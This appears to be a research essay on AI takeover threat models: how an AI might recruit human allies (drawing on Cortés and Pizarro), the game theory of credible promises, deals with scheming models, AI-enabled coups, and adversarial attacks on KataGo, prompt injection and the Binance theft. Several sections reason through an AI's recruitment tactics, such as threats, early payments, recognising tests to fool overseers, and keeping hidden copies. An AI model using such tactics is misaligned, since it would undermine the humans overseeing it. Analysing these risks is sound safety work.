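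### The conquistadors' allies

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, most of them from peoples who resented Aztec rule.

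Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its emperor, and later ruled through puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had about a thousand men, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, but he seized ports around the Indian Ocean, often by taking sides in local conflicts.

A commenter objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and it wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't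 changed.

Disease can't be the whole explanation, since smallpox killed Cortés's allies too and plague played no part in Afonso's victories. But it is compatible with the explanation based on allies, because an empire in chaos has more people who are ready to change sides. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall emphasizes disease, steel weapons and the divisions among native peoples, and gives less credit to exceptional commanders.

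The evidence for the conquistadors' cunning is weaker. Much of it comes from the Spaniards themselves. They wrote to present their conquest as a just war, as Matt Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, a paper in an undergraduate history journal. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, was already thinking of rebelling when he took shelter there, and the Tlaxcalans may have thought they were using him.

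This makes the precedent more worrying in one way, because an AI wouldn't have to create grievances if it could find them. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. But the Spaniards found it harder to keep allies than to find them. Some cities joined Cortés and then left him. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made a puppet emperor, escaped and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements.

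After winning, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well. The Tlaxcalans had little way of knowing this would happen, but anyone an AI approached could read about it.

### An ally's arithmetic

Suppose that an AI asks a general for help. He gains 100 if it keeps its promise, loses 50 if it betrays him, and gets 0 if he stays out. If p is the probability that it keeps the promise, he should join when

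100p − 50(1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3

More generally, with a gain G and a loss L, he needs p to be above L / (G + L). If his loss from betrayal would be 400, because he would spend years in prison, p has to be above 80%.

The general also has to consider whether the AI will win. If it has a 50% chance, and he would lose the same 50 from its defeat as from a betrayal, he must be more than two thirds sure that it would keep its word after winning.

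The AI could try to make trust less important. If it offered him 1,000 instead of 100, p would only need to be about 5% for him to join, but he might find such an offer hard to believe. It could threaten him instead. If staying out would leave him 30 worse off, he should join when p is above 13%, although the threat also gives him a good reason to report the AI while somebody can still stop it.

Paying early works best. If the AI hands over 50 in advance, betrayal leaves the general no worse off than staying out, so he can join without trusting the AI much. But then the AI has to trust the general, who might take the money and go to the police. Cortés had an unusually convenient form of payment, because his allies wanted the Aztecs defeated and were helping him defeat them.

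### Why a growing partner is hard to trust

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would prefer some settlement. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Even when two sides understand each other perfectly, trust can fail, and a bargain with it, if one side will later have both the strength and the incentive to break the bargain and nobody can force it to comply.

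For example, suppose that people and an AI divide something worth 1 every year. People value each year's share 10% less than the previous year's, so having all of it for ever is worth 10 to them. If they fought today, the AI would have a 10% chance of winning everything, and the fight would cost people 1. From next year, its chance of winning will be 80%. The two options are worth:

Fight now: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

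Wait: 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.9

Waiting is worth so little because the AI could demand more once it was stronger. It can give people all of this year's share, but from next year it could insist on 90%, and people would do no better by fighting than by accepting the remaining 10%. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave people 85%, but the AI can't credibly promise one because next year it would have no reason to keep its word.

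People in this example attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept later, as Fearon stresses. This can happen even if the AI is neither cruel nor dishonest. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed.

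Robert Powell (2006) argued that a large, rapid shift in power underlies each of the commitment problems Fearon describes. This makes a fast-growing AI's promises especially hard to trust. A general who could have an AI shut down this year might have no power over it next year, so he would be foolish to give up that power in return for a promised share of the future.

An AI has other problems that a rising state doesn't. Its makers might retrain it so that it no longer wants to keep its promise. It may also be unclear who made the promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the possibility that a deal with one chat session would not bind the model's other sessions. A human ally might reasonably ask how a promise from one of a million copies commits the rest.

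Joining a rising power can also be dangerous because its enemies may try to stop it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that rivals may attack before one of them develops superintelligence. A government that allied with a rapidly improving AI would become a target for the same reason.

### Ways to make a promise credible

Politicians, merchants and criminals have dealt with untrustworthy partners for thousands of years, and an AI could borrow most of their methods.

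| Method | Why an ally might believe the AI | Why the ally might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Cheating one partner would put off others | The AI may soon need no more partners |
| Third party | Somebody else holds the payment until it is due | The AI may become strong enough to take it back |
| Contract | A court can award damages | No court will enforce a plot against the state |
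| Limiting its own growth | It gives up computers or accepts a cap | It may have hidden copies elsewhere |
| Letting the ally test it | The ally can run a copy thousands of times | It may behave well because it recognises a test |

Fearon gives a precedent for an actor limiting its own growth. Great powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. An AI that did the equivalent would be easier to trust, but it would give up the advantage that made it a threat.

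Testing is the one way to establish trust that is available to an AI but not to a human conspirator. Potential allies could run ten thousand copies of an AI and see how many keep their word, which they can't do with a person. The results would be an excellent reason to trust the AI unless it could recognise the tests, in which case it could fool its allies as easily as its overseers.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose making people safer by giving advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Under present law, they argue, an AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it, so it has little to lose by rebelling. In their model, humans and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other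 gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

An agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein think ordinary trade would help. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce a deal that small. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 a side would gain from a successful attack, which would also end trade.

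This seems to contradict Fearon, who compares states to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. He says that no amount of repetition can make them cooperate, because a victim can't retaliate later. The conclusions differ because Fearon's gunslingers gain more from a successful ambush than from peace, while Salib and Goldstein's trading partners gain more from peace if trade goes on for long enough.

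The model assumes that both sides value later gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed, but sometimes no number is enough. If both sides value next year's gains 10% less than this year's, daily trades are worth about 10,400 in total, which is plenty, but weekly trades are worth only about 1,500, which is too little, however long they continue. The payoffs are only illustrations, but the result depends on trade being very valuable or very frequent.

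Salib and Goldstein accept that the peace they propose could fail in other ways. Even in the best case, a side that expects an attack is better off attacking first. Trade also stops protecting people if the AI becomes so strong that it would lose almost nothing by attacking, or if it runs short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their activities private.

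Legal rights would do little for an AI that was recruiting conspirators, because the promises it most needed them to believe would be illegal and so unenforceable. These rights would help an AI that gained power openly much more, because employees, suppliers and investors could enforce their agreements with it and wouldn't need to trust it any more than they trust a large company.

### People can make offers too

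An AI plotting against people might hope to recruit other AIs, which could be easier to win over than generals. But people can make offers to those AIs too. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers an AI that has its own goals but is too weak to take over, and that expects a more capable successor to replace it soon. People could offer to pay it for evidence of its own misbehaviour, or for help in making its successors safe. People also have a negotiating advantage over the successor, because they can talk to this AI before the successor exists.

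The AI would have good reason to doubt promises of payment. It can't own the money or go to court if nobody pays. Redwood Research suggests donating the money to a foundation whose trustees would look after the AI's interests, so the AI would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company that made it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours quick, irreversible payments, since a company can't make promises for future governments.

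People would also have trouble trusting the AI. They can check a confession about sabotaged code straight away, but they could confirm only much later that the AI had kept a promise not to seize power. Incentives might also backfire. Transformer points out that if a company paid $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried making a deal with Claude 3 Opus. They gave it a chance to object to tasks it disliked, instead of pretending to go along with them, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money worked no better than promising to take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare. Claude may have cared more about being heard, or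 it may have been imitating a person who would. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence that paying an AI makes it loyal.

Past deception makes all such offers harder to believe. Developers control what an AI sees, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* emphasises, and they routinely put models in invented situations to test how they behave. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules that would let a model recognise when a company is making a sincere offer. If such rules worked, people would have a coalition-building tool that a plotting AI would find hard to copy.

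### Could an AI do without allies?

An AI with enough copies of itself and enough machines might not need anyone to trust it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about human plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discussed with Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to go along with them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but the special forces ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and their makers had trained them to obey one leader, no one could stop a coup by refusing to take part.

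This argument is strong for a world that already has robot soldiers and automated government offices, but weaker for the period before that, when an AI would still need people to supply electricity, make repairs and hand over the weapons. It might get the weapons by persuading a few senior people that they would remain in charge, so it would still need allies, but fewer.

Those few people would face the commitment problem in its worst form. A dictator with human guards at least knows that they need him to pay them. But a commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the paper, argued that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. The AI could then take power for itself.

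AI labour also makes an AI's early promises less credible. An ally who expects robots to replace him in five years should expect the AI to keep its promises only until about then. If he thinks ahead, he will demand his reward sooner or refuse to join. The AI would do best with allies who don't think that far ahead, or who want something it could deliver within months, such as an election victory or a competitor's ruin.

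## Weaknesses that weaker opponents can exploit

An AI that promised to ruin an ally's competitor would give that competitor a reason to fight back. Even if the competitor were less capable than the AI, it might only need to find one thing the AI does badly and keep making the AI do it. Adversarial exploitability is the degree to which an opponent can defeat a system by searching for its weak points, even if the opponent is weaker overall. It differs from ordinary unreliability because the opponent chooses when the failure happens.

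Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, will do well enough against most people. But an opponent who always plays paper will win 40% of the games and lose 30%. This opponent has found a flaw in one player but isn't good at the game, because always playing paper loses badly to anyone who notices.

Searching for flaws works even when they are rare. Suppose an AI handles all but one in 10,000 situations correctly. If an opponent can try 10,000 random situations on a copy of it, the chance of finding a failure is

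1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 50,000 tries, the chance of finding a situation where the AI fails is over 99%. The opponent can then create that situation whenever it wants, and the AI's excellent average performance won't prevent the failure.

### The attack on KataGo

The best evidence that weaker opponents can exploit a superhuman system comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and is much better than any person.

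In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing at random and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers matched it first with an early version of KataGo, then with stronger ones as it improved.

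The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The wins were close to a technicality, because the attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues added a simple rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

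The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a much more serious attack, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

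Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead, and 95.7% when it searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. An unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

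Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so no single scale of Go skill can rank all three.

People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the same kind of attack against several other leading Go programs. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, beat two of those programs in a few games, winning 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though such a weak player should lose every game.

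### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. Within months, the original attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the old design was the cause. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

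| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice on the trap, December 2023 | Gives away stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | New kind of ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more practice on the trap, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
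| The same | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The Go program KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to be superhuman. In the new "gives away stones" attack, KataGo gave up two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing in time.

The defences helped, as the 4% shows. They also increased the computing power needed for an attack, although the separately trained attacker still needed less than 5% as much as the defender. But no defended program was as robust as a person, since a novice can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation.

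A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could remove, or that there might always be another exploit, however many its developers fixed. The results fall somewhere between these possibilities. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which suggests one persistent gap in what the programs had learned. Tseng and colleagues suspect that practising against an identical opponent causes this gap, because neither side has much reason to explore strange positions that both misjudge.

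Later work has reduced the problem but not ended it. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the older type of network with a transformer and significantly reduced the ring attacker's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. But that test used an existing attacker, and Tseng and colleagues had found that any fixed attack was easy to defend against. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed these exploits among the known imperfections of Go programs.

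Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It was far above human level, it had trained to play against an opponent, and an attacker could only place stones or pass. Go might still be an unusual case. Methods that train a system to find an unexploitable strategy, rather than to beat copies of itself, have worked in poker and might do better in Go too.

### Language models and their copies

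Language models give an opponent far more ways to attack, because almost any text can be used. A model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so someone who can add words to an email or web page it will read may be able to slip in an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Other attackers persuade models to ignore their safety rules. The competition cited in the second Singapore Consensus suggests that such weaknesses were common.

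Those attacks got models to break their developers' rules, which isn't the same as defeating a model in a contest. The AI Security Institute's experiments with Mythos 5 come closer. Adding one instruction to the model's summary of its own work stopped most of the attacks the model attempted, so anyone who could edit that summary had considerable control over what the model did next. A model would presumably be more suspicious of the same instruction in a stranger's email, but a model that is too suspicious refuses genuine orders, as Opus 4.6 did.

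Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, as Pan and colleagues found for agents that share a model. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies guarding its computers, and any given trick has a 1% chance of fooling a copy. If the copies fail independently, a trick fools about ten of them. If they always fail together, one trick in 100 fools all 1,000 and the rest fool none. The average number of copies fooled is the same, but an opponent who tries 100 tricks has a 63% chance of finding one that fools every copy.

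Real copies fall between these extremes, because they work on different tasks and their answers vary at random. Still, their shared flaws are a serious weakness in using copies as a loyal inner circle. Human soldiers quarrel and defect, but a lie that fools one of them won't necessarily fool the next. However, an AI that found the problem first could fix it once and update all its copies, whereas an army would have to retrain each soldier.

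### The Binance theft

In October 2026, Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion to thieves who used the company's AI tool against it. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they offered one of his colleagues a job at a fake company and sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October, they used the colleague's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that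 authorises payments.

In the Binance theft, an AI tool was a "springboard" to a credential for installing software on the company's systems, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new part of the attack and that no other step needed an AI model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

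The thieves may simply have used the tool through a stolen account. Press accounts of the theft don't describe anyone fooling it with specially written text, as the Go attackers fooled KataGo. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, has said the company may have given its internal AI tools too much access, though it hasn't established the final technical cause.

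The case is therefore only weak evidence about blind spots, but it is stronger evidence of the risk in giving an AI access. Whoever controls an AI tool can use all the access people have given it. An AI that had gradually gained access to hundreds of companies would be a very valuable target, because its opponents could get into all of them by hijacking one system.

The theft also shows that exploitation takes patience, as the attackers spent about five months on it. Replacing the first computer stopped one attack, but the attackers kept what they had learned. Binance says it blocked 57 other suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026.

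### What the opponent needs

Wang and colleagues' attacker had access to a copy of its target, which never changed, and a great deal of practice. An AI's opponents wouldn't always have these advantages.

| Condition | KataGo | AI on its developer's servers | AI hidden on its own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Attacker could query its network freely | Developer has everything, including the weights | Only if someone kept a copy |
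| Time | Thousands of processor-days | Months, if people start looking | Until the AI acts |
| Repeated attempts | As many games as needed | Many, in simulation | Many in simulation, few in reality |
| Failure to adapt | Weights stayed fixed | Weights stay fixed between updates | Depends on whether it can retrain itself |

If an AI escaped, its developer would be in the best position to find its weaknesses. The developer would probably still have a copy of the weights, and could search that copy for flaws that the escaped AI shared. The Go researchers did this with their frozen KataGo. The method would work less well once the AI had retrained itself, which is one reason that learning on the job matters.

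Practice against a copy of the AI is useful only if the attacker can tell when it has won. In Go, the score shows this. A simulated takeover would have to include the AI's helpers, its money and the behaviour of governments, and a trick that worked in the simulation might fail in the real world. It would be easier to look for narrower weaknesses, such as a message that makes the AI reveal where its other copies are.

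A sudden strike might leave no time to search for such weaknesses. In a gradual takeover, people would have years to search, but they would need some reason to treat a useful system as an opponent. The AI can adapt only if it notices that something is wrong, and KataGo's confidence shows how an AI could miss the danger until it was too late to respond.

### Whether the weakness favours people

People and institutions are exploitable too. Two Binance engineers installed malware, and seven employees failed a phishing test after the theft, according to InternetUA. Segal pointed out that anyone who falls for a fake job interview on a work computer has a motive to hide it, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. Copies of an AI with a shared goal wouldn't have that motive, so an AI might learn of its mistakes sooner than a company does.

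An AI can't easily search a person for weaknesses the way Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. It can't play a million games against a frozen copy of a general, and he may become suspicious after the first failed trick. It could practise on simulated people, or try one trick on many real ones. These methods would work well for common weaknesses, such as greed or trust in a friendly recruiter, and less well for one general's quirks.

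Attackers may also be AIs, as the Go attacker was. This helps people if they have an AI they can trust, because it could be less capable than the one it was fighting. It took a program to discover the ring attack, but a strong human player could then carry it out. An AI that wants power could also train an attacker against the AI systems that guard banks, laboratories and power stations. Many of these systems are likely to be copies of a few commercial models, so one attack could work against many of them.

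A stronger system could also look for its own flaws before its opponents do, and an AI with Bostrom's hacking superpower presumably would. A Go program trained on a small version of this, nine rounds of attack and defence, still lost to new attackers. But Tseng and colleagues report that finding each new attack took 18 times as much computing power as training against it, so they think that finding attacks with less computing power might eventually produce a robust program. An AI with much more computing power than its opponents could search for longer.

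An AI's copies might share its blind spots, so to find them it would do better to train new attackers from scratch, as Wang and colleagues did. A general AI could also read about its weaknesses, which KataGo can't do, but like Mythos 5 it might not act on what it knew.
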